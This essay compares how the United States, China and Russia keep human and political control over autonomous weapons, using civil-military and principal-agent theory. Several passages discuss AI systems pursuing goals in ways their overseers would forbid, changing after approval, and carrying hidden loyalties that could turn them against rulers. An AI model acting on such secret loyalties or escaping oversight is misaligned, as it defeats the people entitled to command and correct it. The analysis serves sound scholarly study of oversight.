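# Human control of military AI under civilian and party control: the United States, China and Russia compared

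## Civilian control, party control and human control of weapons

Human control of military AI is the role people keep in decisions to use force once software can find and attack targets. The governments of the United States, China and Russia all promise it, but the people they have in mind draw their authority from different sources and answer to different supervisors. Political scientists who study civil-military relations have long worked on a related problem, which is how the rulers of a state get an armed force to do what they want. Their work offers a way to judge how much a promise of human control means in a particular army.

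Suppose a captain sends six attack drones against armoured vehicles moving through a valley. Before launch, the captain's unit limits each drone to a set area on the map, forty minutes of flight, tracked military vehicles and one attack. Ten minutes into the flight, jamming cuts the radio link, and each drone must now attack or fly home according to those limits. Five find no matching vehicle and return. The sixth finds one and destroys it.

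Most drones in service could not do this. *Defining Autonomy*, by two analysts at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, describes a typical Russian or Ukrainian strike as the work of three to six people for a single small drone, including a commander who decides whether to attack. A drone that loses its link to the operator usually falls or drifts off course. This weakness is a major reason armies want machines that can keep operating on their own.

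Software picked out the vehicle that was struck in the valley, and the captain never saw it. But software cannot be held responsible, and diplomats at the United Nations provisionally agree on this principle. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by the group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems, places the duties of the law of war on states, warring parties and individuals, and none on machines. Responsibility for the strike is hard to assign because several people's decisions led to it, and none of them chose that particular vehicle. The captain drew the box. An engineer set how closely an object must resemble a tracked vehicle before the drone treats it as one. Officials approved the weapon for service, and a president or a party chairman sent the force to the valley. The same difficulty applies to the five drones that came home, since somebody had chosen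 "return" over "keep searching".

### Autonomy and the loop

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. This is in substance the definition in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs such weapons in the US forces. The definition depends on what the operator does, regardless of how sophisticated the machine is. (The department, called the Pentagon here, is the Department of Defense in statute and the Department of War in recent executive documents.)

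The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, matches the Pentagon's categories to three positions a human can occupy. A human *in the loop* selects the targets, and the weapon attacks only those. A human *on the loop* watches a weapon that selects and attacks targets by itself, and can stop it. A human *out of the loop* has no part once the system is running.

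The distinction between the first position and the others is narrow. Under the Pentagon's definitions, an operator can select either a single target or a group of targets. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a group, but a model of tank does not. If the captain had ordered an attack on one column that the unit had already spotted, the captain would have been in the loop, even with nobody at the controls at the end. But "tracked military vehicles inside the box" is a category, so the drones were autonomous. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the UN expert group made the same distinction on 4 September 2026, saying that people have chosen a group of targets only if those planning or carrying out the attack determined it themselves. The chair added that the classification depends on what a system can do, regardless of its designers' purpose. Under wording that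 the GGE on LAWS had provisionally agreed, setting limits in advance does not take a weapon out of the autonomous category.

The three positions describe a situation that can change in mid-flight. Until the jamming began, the captain's unit was on the loop because it could watch the drones and call them off. The enemy's jamming then put the unit out of the loop, though no superior had ordered the change.

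Public debate often blurs these distinctions. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* criticizes people for using "semi-autonomous", "operator-supervised" and "lethal autonomous" interchangeably. The CSIS analysts object that readers of the definition picture a drone, when the software that chooses the target may be directing hundreds of drones at once. They would count that software as a weapon system too. If they are right, any human in control is often at a headquarters, some way from the launch site.

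### Two phrases for human control

Humanitarian organisations usually ask for "meaningful human control". The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) repeated the demand in November 2026, when a UN conference in Geneva failed to open negotiations on a binding treaty, as Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports. "Meaningful" excludes control by a person who presses a button without the time, knowledge or power to do otherwise. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human*, an essay from a Canadian peace research institute, gives two test cases: a supervisor of a drone fleet who cannot intervene in real time, and an operator who approves a target picked by a neural network whose reasoning the operator cannot follow. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) also makes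 meaningful control depend on the weapon, which must identify, select and engage targets in an adequately predictable and reliable way.

The Pentagon's phrase is "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service points out that "appropriate" is deliberately flexible. According to a 2018 US government paper, the right level differs between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions within one weapon. The Congressional Research Service also notes that "judgment" covers broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and does not require anyone to control it manually.

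Under the American wording, the captain may have exercised enough judgment by drawing the box and setting the clock. The ICRC would ask how well the captain could foresee what a drone would do inside the box. The flexibility of the American wording is useful because a ship under attack by a salvo of missiles may have seconds to respond, and a rule that demanded as much human involvement there as in a planned raid would be hard to defend. The drawback is that an armed force can hardly fail a standard whose level it sets itself. "Meaningful" is open to a milder form of the same objection, because someone still has to decide what makes control meaningful.

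Negotiators have tried to combine the two terms in the draft of the GGE on LAWS, which calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The Cove, an Australian Army website, records other variants, including Britain's "appropriate human oversight". Human Rights Watch's *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026) takes the sensible view that the substance matters more than the term.

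Neither the Pentagon directive's standard nor the UN draft's specifies which human must exercise control, or on whose authority. The directive refers to commanders and operators, which narrows the choice to certain jobs. The UN draft calls for a "responsible chain of command and control" but does not specify who heads it. An army that had overthrown its government, or a general who ignored the president, could meet either standard, provided the officers in charge understood their weapons and set careful limits on them.

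The gap makes sense because the law of war protects people from unlawful attack whoever rules, and it binds both sides alike. A text that needs the consent of 128 states is also a poor place to judge their governments. Russia openly defends the gap. In the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, a transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, the Russian delegate calls human control important for compliance with the law but asks that states be left to decide its "specific forms and methods". To find out which human a state has in mind, one has to look at how it controls its armed forces in general.

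### The older problem

A military strong enough to protect the state can also seize power. Or it can leave the leaders in office but ignore them, for example by delaying orders it dislikes or telling them only what suits it. Peter Feaver, an American political scientist, calls this second behavior "shirking" and models it as the problem of an employer who cannot watch an employee all day. Keeping the military weak would prevent both problems but invite attack from abroad.

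In established democracies, weak civilian oversight of the military is a greater danger than a coup. Risa Brooks argues in *Civil–Military Relations in Democracy* that because officers there rarely disobey openly, people mistakenly assume civilian control is intact as long as the military follows orders. Brooks describes control as a continuing process in which elected leaders and their staffs scrutinise what the military plans and does, and the leaders have the last word because they answer to the public. Civilian control could therefore fail even if the military obeyed every order, because nobody in government knew enough to give the right ones.

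The best-known theory of how to keep an army obedient is Samuel Huntington's, from *The Soldier and the State* (1957). Under what he called *objective control*, political leaders let officers run a separate military sphere, the expert management of violence, and officers in return stay out of politics and serve whoever lawfully holds office. Under *subjective control*, a civilian group, such as a social class or a party, gains power over the officers by filling their ranks with its own people or its own beliefs. Huntington preferred objective control because civilians are never a single body, and rival groups will compete for an army that belongs to one of them. The phrase "civilian control" doesn't specify which civilians are in control, just as "human control" doesn't specify which human is.

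The main objection to Huntington is that nobody can find the border between the two spheres when it matters. The captain's box looks like a purely professional matter, but if it were moved five hundred metres and touched a neighbouring country, it would become a matter for the head of government. The choice to let a machine select targets belongs to both spheres from the start. In War on the Rocks' *Technology and Future War Will Test U.S. Civil-Military Relations*, Brooks expects commanders to accept some risk for the military advantage and civilians to fear the political consequences if machines kill. Each side could claim the decision under Huntington's bargain. Brooks also expects AI to widen the knowledge gap between them, since civilians will need technical training to question what officers tell them and officers may struggle to explain a machine's output.

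Huntington's defenders can fairly reply that leaders must leave many decisions to officers, since a president who approved every search box would ruin the army's ability to fight. His distinction is a good description of two ways to win obedience, but it is much less useful for judging which decisions about autonomous weapons a government can safely leave to officers.

### Party armies and coup-proofing

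A *party army* owes its obedience to a ruling party and serves the state through that party. Party leaders are usually civilians, but they lead an organisation that does not expect to lose power, whereas under civilian control the army's duty is to public offices, whoever wins them. To secure the army's obedience, the party sets up committees in army units, decides promotions partly on political grounds, and may place a political officer beside the commander. The Bolsheviks appointed such officers in 1918 because they needed the skills of former tsarist officers but did not trust them.

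This is a very full form of subjective control, but the officers need not be amateurs, because a party can demand both loyalty and expertise. Its advantage over democratic control is that the leadership hears about each unit from its own people and does not have to rely on the commander's word. Its drawbacks are that political work takes time and that two people who share a command may disagree or each wait for the other to act.

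*Coup-proofing* means taking measures to keep the armed forces from overthrowing the government. James Quinlivan's 1999 study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria describes the usual methods, which include giving posts to relatives and other trusted groups, maintaining a second armed force to balance the regular army, and having several security agencies watch the soldiers and one another. Rulers may also rotate commanders before they build a following, or restrict contact between units. Many of these measures make an army less able to fight. For example, units that may not talk to each other cannot easily fight together. Caitlin Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* (2015) shows that Iraqi forces fought Iran poorly while Saddam Hussein kept them under such restrictions, and that parts of them fought much better once he relaxed the rules late in the war.

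Coup-proofing also affects the choice of drones. A ruler who fears the officer corps may prefer drones that return when they lose their link, even if they miss targets, because drones that carry on would be operating within limits set by a captain. The same ruler might welcome autonomous weapons that take orders only from the ruler's office. Observers could mistake either preference for caution about AI or for firm human control.

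The three armed forces in question sit differently in this picture.

The US Constitution makes the elected president commander-in-chief, and orders pass through a civilian secretary of defence to the senior commanders. Congress writes the laws and the budget, and its armed services committees call civilian and military leaders to testify.

China's armed forces belong to the Communist Party, which commands them through its Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping. Military commanders share responsibility for their units with political commissars, who are party officers.

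Russia's constitution makes the president supreme commander-in-chief, and no party has run the forces since the Soviet Union ended. Control depends heavily on the president personally. Security services watch the officers, and a separate National Guard answers directly to the president.

### Four questions for any armed force

The same questions fit all three, and the drones in the valley show what each one asks for.

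1. **Who may command?** Some person or body has the right, under the state's constitution, its laws or its party's rules, to send the drones at all. That may or may not be the one who sent them.

2. **How does authority reach the machine?** The route runs from that leader down to the box on the captain's map, by way of the officials who approved the weapon and the engineers who tuned it. At each step someone could have tightened the limits or passed them on unread.

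3. **Who checks?** Somebody other than the captain has to learn what the sixth drone hit, from evidence the captain does not control, and must be able to act on it.

4. **What happens when the order or the leader is in doubt?** The captain may believe the attack is unlawful, or two people may claim the presidency on the same night. A human crew can hesitate, refuse or telephone someone. A drone that has lost its link keeps to the limits it took off with until the forty minutes run out.

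## Modelling delegation from a political leader to a machine

Feaver's comparison of an army to an unwatched employee draws on economics. The employer is the *principal*, a person or body that authorises another to act on its behalf. The employee is the *agent*, who acts for the principal, usually knows the job better and may want something different. In *Armed servants*, Feaver (2003) argues that officers' obedience depends on whether they expect civilians to notice disobedience and respond to it.

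In this theory, an army shirks when it pursues aims other than the leader's, however hard it works. *Agency Theory*, an essay that applies Feaver's model to African states, compares military advice to a mechanic's advice to a car owner. The owner cannot tell which repairs are necessary, and the mechanic earns more from expensive ones. Generals who dislike a mission can likewise overstate what it would require.

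Feaver also distinguishes two things that civilians want, protection from enemies and control over decisions, including the decision about which matters to leave to officers. The captain with the six drones could provide the first while undermining the second, by secretly drawing a larger box than orders allowed and destroying the vehicle the government wanted destroyed. This would be shirking even if everybody were pleased with the result. "In a democracy, civilians have the right to be wrong," Feaver writes, and an officer who corrects their mistakes without telling them takes that right away.

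### Watching, obeying and punishing

The leader moves first, by choosing how closely to monitor. Civilians can select officers carefully and then leave them alone. They can rely on what Feaver calls "fire alarms", meaning outsiders such as journalists, think tanks and rival services who have their own reasons to report problems. They can use "police patrols", meaning audits, hearings and compulsory reports. They can also write tighter orders or, as a last resort, take back a decision they had delegated. *Civilian Rumsfeld* (Owens, 2003) explains that civilians monitor less closely when monitoring is more burdensome. Their choice also depends on how far they expect the military to obey anyway.

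Officers then work or shirk. The more their preferences differ from the civilians', the more they gain by shirking. In Feaver's model, officers want autonomy and policies that do not waste soldiers' lives, but they also have a sense of honour, which inclines them to obey. They weigh any gain from shirking against the chance of being caught and the chance of then being punished.

Most writing on principals and agents assumes that the principal can punish the agent. Feaver doesn't, because officers, unlike a firm's employees, command armed forces, and some coups have begun in response to attempted punishment. Civilians can cut a budget, retire a general at a lower rank, convene a court martial or stop asking for the general's advice. Whether they are willing to depends largely on their political strength relative to the officer's.

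Two American cases show how much this last choice matters. In 1951 Harry Truman, an unpopular president, dismissed Douglas MacArthur, a war hero. Owens, summarising Feaver, writes that the dismissal taught officers to expect punishment, and that during the Cold War they mostly did as civilians wished despite wide disagreements. By the 1990s the disagreements had grown, and officers doubted that Bill Clinton would punish anyone. Clinton also faced an unusually powerful and popular chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, Colin Powell. In *Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment*, Bessner and Lorber (2012) used the same two generals to study when civilians punish, because they saw little doubt that both had been insubordinate. Powell's offence was scuttling Clinton's plan to let gay Americans serve openly.

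Owens then complains that there was practically no civilian oversight in the Clinton years. That is hard to reconcile with the theory Owens has just summarised, in which civilians monitored officers intrusively in the 1990s but officers still shirked because the threat of punishment had gone.

### A simplified condition

A single line captures the officer's choice. It is a simplification, much cruder than Feaver's own model. The agent complies when

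*chance of detection × chance of punishment × size of penalty > gain from shirking*

Suppose a commander has orders to keep search boxes away from a village road and would gain 2, in arbitrary units, by ignoring them. The penalty, a ruined career, is a loss of 10. Inspectors have an even chance of noticing. If civilians punish six in ten of the offences they discover, the expected penalty is 0.5 × 0.6 × 10 = 3. That exceeds 2, so the commander complies. If they punish only three in ten, the expected penalty falls to 1.5 and the commander shirks, even though inspectors are just as likely to notice.

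In this example, obedience requires a chance of punishment above 0.4. A leader who cannot raise that chance above 0.3 could still restore obedience by raising the chance of detection above two thirds, or the penalty above 13.3. But the three terms are multiplied together, so even perfect detection does not deter disobedience if the leader will never punish it.

The line leaves out the burden that monitoring and punishment place on the leader, and it assumes the officer can only accept the terms or break them. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, expect the two sides to bargain tacitly over how many resources the president commits to a crisis, as new technology lets presidents see more and officers feel they are losing autonomy. An officer who can no longer cut corners unseen may hold out for a larger force at the start.

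### From the leader to the drone

Air University's *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* describes democratic control as nested delegation. A leader delegates to a commander, the commander to an operator and the operator to a machine. Everyone between the leader and the machine is both an agent and a principal. A captain, for example, is an agent when receiving orders and a principal when setting the limits on a drone.

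The leader's intention can be partly lost at each handover. If each of the three handovers preserves it 90% of the time, and the errors are independent, it survives all three about 73% of the time. These figures are invented, but they show how a leader can have reasonably good subordinates at every level and still get poor results at the lowest one.

Recent proposals for AI systems try to stop authority from growing as it is delegated. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) bars an agent from delegating more authority than it received. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a legal proposal, would narrow the permitted actions at each step of delegation and register each drone in a swarm separately, so that investigators could still attribute a drone's acts to a commander after it was destroyed. This would help with weapons that destroy the evidence when they explode, but the proposal does not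 address bad decisions made within the permitted limits.

AI can also remove links in the chain of command. Risa Brooks, in War on the Rocks, imagines the commander of an aircraft carrier's strike group telling a system to "protect the carrier", bypassing the officers who now coordinate the defence. The order would pass through fewer people, so it would be distorted less, but fewer people would be able to notice if something was wrong with it.

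"Protect the carrier" resembles *mission command*, in which commanders tell subordinates what to achieve and let them decide how. *Meaningful Human Command* (2026) applies it to an uncrewed vehicle that evacuates a wounded soldier. The commander states the purpose and sets bounds and risk thresholds, the vehicle carries out the evacuation within them, and a review follows. This frees other people for their main jobs and exposes a machine to risks that a medic would otherwise face. But someone has to build into the vehicle beforehand what a human subordinate would know without being told, such as that the purpose is to save the patient and that a hospital under shellfire is a poor destination.

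### An agent that fears nothing

Punishment does not deter a machine, so the penalty in the condition is zero, and the left side is therefore zero however good the inspectors are. The right side is also zero, because software cannot advance a career or gain comfort by shirking. The inequality no longer predicts anything, because it describes a choice between obeying and disobeying, which the drone in the valley did not make.

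An AI system can still do what its principal does not want. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, examine how well six standard assumptions of principal-agent theory fit AI in public agencies such as tax and welfare offices. The assumption of a self-interested agent needed the most revision. They write that AI systems lack intentions, but that biased training data, specification errors and poorly defined objectives can all make outputs diverge from the principal's goals. They study civilian administration, but this part of their argument does not depend on the civilian setting.

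The captain's instruction to attack tracked military vehicles could go wrong because the objective is badly stated or because a situation is unforeseen. Some armies use tracked ambulances, and a drone that destroyed one would have followed its target description. The fault would lie with whoever wrote the description without excluding vehicles marked with a red cross. In an unforeseen situation, the description may be sound, but the software misidentifies the target. For example, if engineers trained it on summer pictures, it could mistake a farmer's snow-covered digger for a gun carriage.

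More sophisticated software does not remove the difficulty. *Secret Agent Man*, by Adam Elkus in War on the Rocks, contrasts a program that follows fixed rules with one that weighs alternatives against a goal. The first never makes a decision its programmer did not anticipate, so it may do terrible things in circumstances the programmer did not foresee. The second may calculate that the best way to reach its goal is one its owners would have forbidden if they had thought of it.

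The agent may also change after the principal has decided to trust it. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* treats this as one of its main departures from the older theory, since an artificial agent can go on learning once it has authority. People change too, but usually more slowly than a software update can change a machine. If the weapon changes, the tests that justified its limits are evidence only about the earlier version.

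So the model needs two parts. For the machine, the leader has to estimate how often and how badly it will fail, and set limits accordingly. The compliance condition still holds for the people who specify, test, authorise and use the system, and any sanction has to fall on them. Some of them work for companies rather than the armed forces.

Their incentives can be weak, because an offence may come to light only after the machine fails. Suppose a tester gains 2 by skipping a week of trials in snow. If nobody examines the trials, the omission is detected only when a drone later fails in snow and an investigator traces the failure back to it. If the chance of such a failure is one in five and the chance of tracing it is one in two, the probability of detection is 0.1. With a 0.6 probability of punishment once detected and a penalty of 10, as before, the expected penalty is 0.6, far below the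 gain. An inspector who reads the trial records before approval and catches half of all omissions brings it back up to 3. With machines, a principal therefore gains much more from inspecting before approval than from punishing after a failure.

Distance also lets officers blame the technology for their own decisions. Brooks warns that civilians may suspect them of doing so, and sometimes the civilians would be right. A commander who wanted the wider box can say that the software drifted. Unless someone can tell a malfunction from a decision, the chance of detection falls for every human in the chain.

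A log of what an AI system considered and rejected can help hold a commander to account. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from DKI APCSS, a US defence department institute in Hawaii, argues that AI can make decisions easier to trace than human ones, which stress and bad memory have always obscured. The paper locates the ethical problem in unpredictability, because the law of war requires commanders to reasonably foresee what their weapons will do. This seems right, and it limits what logs can achieve. If a weapon hits an ambulance, the log can explain the strike afterwards, but the commander needed to know about that risk before launch.

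Delegation to a machine may also be harder to reverse. In Feaver's model, civilians can always take a decision back from the military as a last resort. Wuttke and colleagues point out that a government that has replaced its human experts with AI may no longer be able to do this, because it has lost the skills and spent the money. An army that had stopped training drone pilots would face the same problem if it lost confidence in the software.

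### Would a ruler who fears the officers want such weapons?

So far the principal has been a leader who worries about shirking. Some rulers worry more about a coup, and for them the theory yields two opposite predictions.

One view is that authoritarian rulers will want autonomous systems because machines do not plot against them. Hill and Gerras (2024), who teach at the US Army War College, expect this of Russia and China. They write that autonomous systems reduce a regime's dependence on soldiers who might one day challenge it and increase central control over operations. Heather Roff's essay *Autonomous Weapons and Incentives for Oppression* (Duck of Minerva, 2016) made a similar case about repression at home. Roff argues that every tyranny so far has relied on people to terrorise the population, and that the ruler has to keep some of them content because people are fickle and want to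 be paid. A ruler would not have to pay autonomous weapons or keep them content.

Roff considers the reply that every ruler needs large institutions staffed by people. Perhaps the best answer comes from a reader's comment beneath the essay, which points out that the machines need not replace everyone. If riot-control robots still required remote operators, a smaller number of operators could work in a handful of buildings, with digital records of everything they did and a few armed loyalists at the door.

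The opposite prediction is that a fearful ruler will resist autonomy because it loosens central control. It follows from Caitlin Talmadge's work, which is about soldiers rather than software. *Different Threats, Different Militaries* (Talmadge 2016) argues that rulers organise their armies against the most immediate threat to the regime. This is often a coup, even when there is a strong enemy at the border. Rulers usually have time to adapt to an insurgency or a foreign war, but seldom get a chance to recover from underestimating a coup.

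Talmadge's *The Dictator's Army* centres on how a ruler's fear of a coup affects promotion, training, command and information. Such a ruler passes over officers who win battles, because soldiers might follow them. The ruler also restricts exercises, because they put armed units on the move, and keeps even small tactical decisions at the top. Officers are not allowed to talk freely to one another, and they learn not to report bad news to their superiors. Talmadge finds that these rulers often suppress technical skill, whereas James Quinlivan had expected them to encourage it, on the theory that expert officers understand how risky a coup is.

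South Vietnam is Talmadge's main example. President Ngo Dinh Diem, who survived several plots before one succeeded in 1963, ran a private line of command from the palace to the corps and divisions, bypassing the general staff. The paratroopers, marines and rangers each had separate chains of command, so that one force could be used against another. In the first half of 1969, under a later president who feared a coup just as much, 66 per cent of the army's manoeuvre battalions did no training. North Vietnam was also authoritarian, with a thoroughly political army, but its ruling party had little fear of a coup. It promoted officers on merit, trained its troops hard and let field commanders make decisions.

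An army equipped with autonomous weapons needs nearly everything that Diem suppressed. Someone in the field has to set the weapons' limits. Units must test the weapons in realistic exercises and share sensor data, and officers must report failures honestly or nobody will correct the software. The officers who become good at this are the capable, well-connected people whom a frightened ruler removes.

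The predictions conflict partly because Hill and Gerras imagine a machine controlled by the central leadership, while Talmadge's logic applies to one controlled by a captain. Central control requires a working communications link, which is reasonable to assume in a capital city but not in a valley under heavy jamming.

Talmadge's evidence also suggests that a ruler's willingness to delegate may depend on distance from the capital. South Vietnam's rulers let the 1st Division, which fought near the northern border and far from the presidential palace, become a proper fighting force. A ruler who fears a coup might likewise allow field commanders autonomous weapons on a distant front, but near the capital allow them only to a guard force under the ruler's personal command. The ruler might relax these limits as a war dragged on, since *When War Helps Civil–military Relations* (Talmadge and Piplani,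 2016) finds that the risk of a coup declines during prolonged wars between states.

A large order for autonomous weapons would therefore fit either prediction. Researchers would learn more from finding out who can change the target list, who approves software updates and what the drone does when it loses its link. The Chinese evidence is similarly mixed. Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, interprets Xi Jinping's purges and the turn to AI as a single bet on machines over commanders, while the army's own newspaper insists that commanders decide.

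The claim that machines do not plot also needs qualifying. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* agrees that AI could free a dictator from dependence on other people, but warns that an AI system could have secret loyalties that are hard to detect. Someone who wanted to turn a robotic guard against a ruler would then need to corrupt only a few engineers, whereas Diem's enemies needed generals and their troops. The ruler would therefore have more reason to fear each potential traitor, even though there would be fewer of them.

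### Objections to the model

Many soldiers would find this model insulting because its penalty calculations leave out the most important reason they obey, which is that they think it right. Feaver replies that honour belongs in the model as one of the military's preferences. If a sense of duty halves the commander's gain from shirking, from 2 to 1, an expected penalty of 1.5 is enough to make the commander comply, even with a president who rarely punishes. *Principled Agents* (2017) extends this by building the culture of the different American services into the theory.

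The reply works, but it needs evidence for the norm that is independent of the obedience the norm is meant to explain. Otherwise an analyst can set honour at whatever value fits the behaviour, and the model predicts nothing because it can explain any outcome. *Agency Theory* identifies a similar problem in Huntington, who explains civilian control by professionalism but defines professionalism partly as submission to civilians. Norms may also be too general to help with machines. *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* (Feaver and Kohn 2021) reports that senior American officers support civilian control in principle but have given little thought to how it works. An officer could sincerely support the principle without suspecting that politicians should have a say in the similarity threshold in a drone's software. The drone itself has no honour to make up for weak supervision, and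 if its software replaces an operator who might have balked at an order, that restraint is lost.

Another objection is that Feaver built the theory for the United States. He limits it to countries where the military sees itself as the civilians' agent and accepts their right to punish it, which seems to exclude most one-party states and dictatorships. *Agency Theory* argues that he is too cautious, because wherever a civilian government really exists, it and the army will manoeuvre against each other, and one can ask what each can see and whom it can punish. Feaver himself calls a coup the most extreme form of shirking.

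One-party states may meet his condition better than many weak democracies do. Slater (2023), in *The Origins of Military Supremacy in Dictatorships*, finds that armies that authoritarian mass parties created from scratch have generally stayed subordinate, and Talmadge expects such regimes to fear coups about as little as stable democracies do. The party then takes the place of the civilians in the model. The model fits less well when a ruler dominates the state alone and no institution would outlast the ruler's arrest.

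Feaver counts Stalin's purges among the ways to punish an army, but a penalty deters shirking only if officers can avoid it by obeying. The commander in the earlier example expects a penalty of 3 for shirking. If a suspicious ruler also ruins one loyal officer in five, obedience carries an expected penalty of 2. Obeying then saves the commander only 1, which is less than the 2 to be gained by shirking, so harsher rule makes the commander less obedient. Applying the model to a dictatorship therefore requires knowing the chance that an innocent officer suffers, a figure that outsiders can rarely obtain.

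The hardest objection for the American case is that Washington lacks a unified principal, which Wuttke and colleagues list among the standard assumptions. *Civilian Control of the Military* notes that the Constitution gives both the executive and the legislature responsibility for the armed forces. It argues that an assertive Congress, though a proper check on the president, is likely to weaken civilian control by diluting executive authority. If the president and Congress want different things, an officer can side with either and still claim to be obedient.

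Feaver's theory offers a partial answer, since its civilians care about who decides as well as what is decided. An officer given contradictory instructions can ask those entitled to resolve them, and shirks by quietly choosing the instruction he or she prefers. A human chain of command can therefore work with ambiguity for a long time, asking again whenever a case comes up. But a drone's harm limit cannot be left blank until the politicians agree, so if the president and Congress have not settled on a number, an engineer will choose one.

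## Establishing who may legitimately command the system

Each officer above the captain in the valley got the right to give orders from a superior. The person at the top has no superior and relies instead on a constitution, a law or a party's rules for that right. The *legitimate principal* is the person or body those rules entitle to command. Identifying it means asking why soldiers owe obedience, and who could lawfully overrule or remove the person they obey.

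### The United States: obedience to an office

American officers swear to "support and defend the Constitution" in an oath that does not mention the president. Enlisted soldiers swear the same loyalty but also promise to obey the president and their officers, in line with regulations and military law. An officer therefore owes the president obedience only because the Constitution makes the president commander-in-chief. At noon on inauguration day, soldiers owe their obedience to the new president without having to swear again.

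The framers chose a single commander because they feared quarrels among several. The legal scholar John Yoo cites Alexander Hamilton's argument that directing a war calls for "the exercise of power by a single hand", and notes that few people at the time disagreed.

By statute, the chain of command runs from the president to the secretary of defence and then to the combatant commanders, who direct operations in a region such as the Pacific or a field such as cyber warfare. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's highest-ranking officer, advises both civilian leaders but commands no troops. Anyone who left the forces recently needs an exemption from Congress to serve as secretary. Officers serve "at the pleasure of the president", as World Politics Review's *U.S. Civil-Military Relations’ Neglected Component* puts it, so a president can remove a general from a post at any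 time.

Congress is the neglected part of civilian control in the United States. It raises and funds the forces, makes rules for them and declares war. It can overrule the president by passing a law, though it needs two-thirds of both houses if the president vetoes the bill. Such a law can limit the orders a president may lawfully give. In 1799 Congress let the navy seize American ships sailing to French ports, but John Adams's administration told its captains to stop ships coming from French ports as well. Captain George Little followed those instructions, and in *Little v. Barreme* (1804) the Supreme Court made him pay damages because the president could not authorize a seizure that the statute did not allow.

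Voters can replace a president every four years. Between elections, civilian officials can remove or suspend a president, and military officers have no vote in either process. The House of Representatives can impeach a president, and the Senate can convict by a two-thirds vote. The vice-president and a majority of the cabinet can suspend a president they judge unable to serve, but if the president objects, they need two-thirds of both houses to prevail.

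### Two principals who want different things

Deborah Avant's *Political Institutions and Military Change* (1994) uses the number of an army's civilian principals to explain why some armies adapt to the wars their governments want fought and others do not. It compares the US Army in Vietnam with the British army in the Boer War and Malaya. A British cabinet normally controls parliament, so British officers answered to a single authority and adapted to its demands. American officers answered to a president and a Congress with separate electoral interests, who found it hard to agree on how to supervise the army. The US Army could therefore keep preparing for conventional war while presidents pressed it to learn counterinsurgency.

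Harnly (2021), in *More Is Not Always Better*, studied the US Air Force and found that officers often do not gain freedom when their principals disagree. Many scholars infer that they do, because they can play one principal off against another. In 2013 the Air Force wanted to retire the A-10, an ageing ground-attack aircraft, and expected to save $4.2 billion. President Obama backed the plan. Thirty-three members of Congress objected, most of them with air bases in their states or districts, and Congress then banned the retirement year after year. The Air Force lost despite the president's support because the decision was about money, which Congress controls.

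The Air Force wanted to keep space operations for itself, and most of Congress at first agreed. President Trump pressed for a separate service until Congress created the Space Force in 2019. Air Force leaders still had considerable freedom in carrying out the decision, because the law was vague about the tasks and many of its deadlines were years away. In Harnly's analysis, an armed service has the least freedom when a decision is specific, immediate, lasting and easy to enforce.

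This applies readily to autonomous weapons. A statute that barred the Pentagon from fielding drones that attack without a link to an operator would leave officers almost no discretion, while one that asked for "appropriate" human judgment would leave the choice to the department. But Harnly's cases are about equipment and organisation. Congress can refuse to pay for a drone much more easily than it can stop a president from sending it into combat, since the fighting may be over before a bill passes.

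Divided authority also complicates the usual test of civilian control. Friend and Weiner (2022) suggest checking whether decisions follow civilian policymakers' preferences when officers disagree with them. When the civilians disagree among themselves, an analyst first has to establish which of them had authority over the matter. Officers can also lawfully exploit the split, because Senate committees ask nominees for senior posts to promise to give Congress their personal views when asked, even if those views differ from the administration's.

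### China: the Party commands the gun

Chinese soldiers owe obedience to the Communist Party. Major Yuhan Lim (2026), in *Should Modern Western Militaries Have Political Commissars?*, traces the principle that "the Party commands the gun" to a conference at Gutian in 1929, when the Communists had an army but did not yet govern China. They founded the People's Republic twenty years later, and the army remained under the party's command. Recruits promise to obey the party's leadership before they promise to serve the people or defend the motherland.

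China formally has a state commander. The Central Military Commission (CMC) is both a party body chosen by the party's Central Committee and a state body elected by the National People's Congress, the legislature. The two have the same members. Under the constitution, the legislature can remove the state commission's chairman. According to Asia Society's *Military* (2024), the defence ministry has no operational authority and mainly handles relations with foreign armed forces, so orders to the regional theatre commands bypass the premier's government.

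Lim, a Singapore Army officer who thinks Western forces might gain from having commissars, considers the contrast with America overdrawn because American forces also follow the strategy of whichever party is in power. He is right about policy, but an American captain stops taking direction from that party when it leaves office. A Chinese captain has sworn to obey one particular party, and Chinese law has no provision for transferring that duty to another party, for example after a lost election.

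One clear advantage of the Chinese arrangement over the American one is that no rival institution can lawfully give the army contrary instructions. This advantage holds only if officers can tell who speaks for the party.

### The Chairman Responsibility System

For years at a time, it was unclear who legitimately commanded China's army. Snape finds in *PLA Tremors and the Chairman in Charge* that for over a third of the three decades before Xi Jinping took power in 2012, one person led the party while another chaired the Central Military Commission. From 2002 to 2004, Jiang Zemin commanded the army without a seat on the party's Central Committee, while Hu Jintao led the party.

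The Chairman Responsibility System is Xi's remedy, though the idea is old. The Diplomat's *Chinese President Demands ‘Absolute Loyalty’ From Military* (2017) points out that China's constitution already made the chairman responsible for all the commission's work. Snape dates that clause to 1982 and notes that it referred only to the state commission. The party's charter had no equivalent until 2017. The legislature confirms the state commission four to six months after the party chooses its own, so a new party chairman could for a while have faced an outgoing state chairman with a stronger written claim. The 2017 amendment closed this gap, and party doctrine now treats it as a rule that the general secretary also chairs the CMC.

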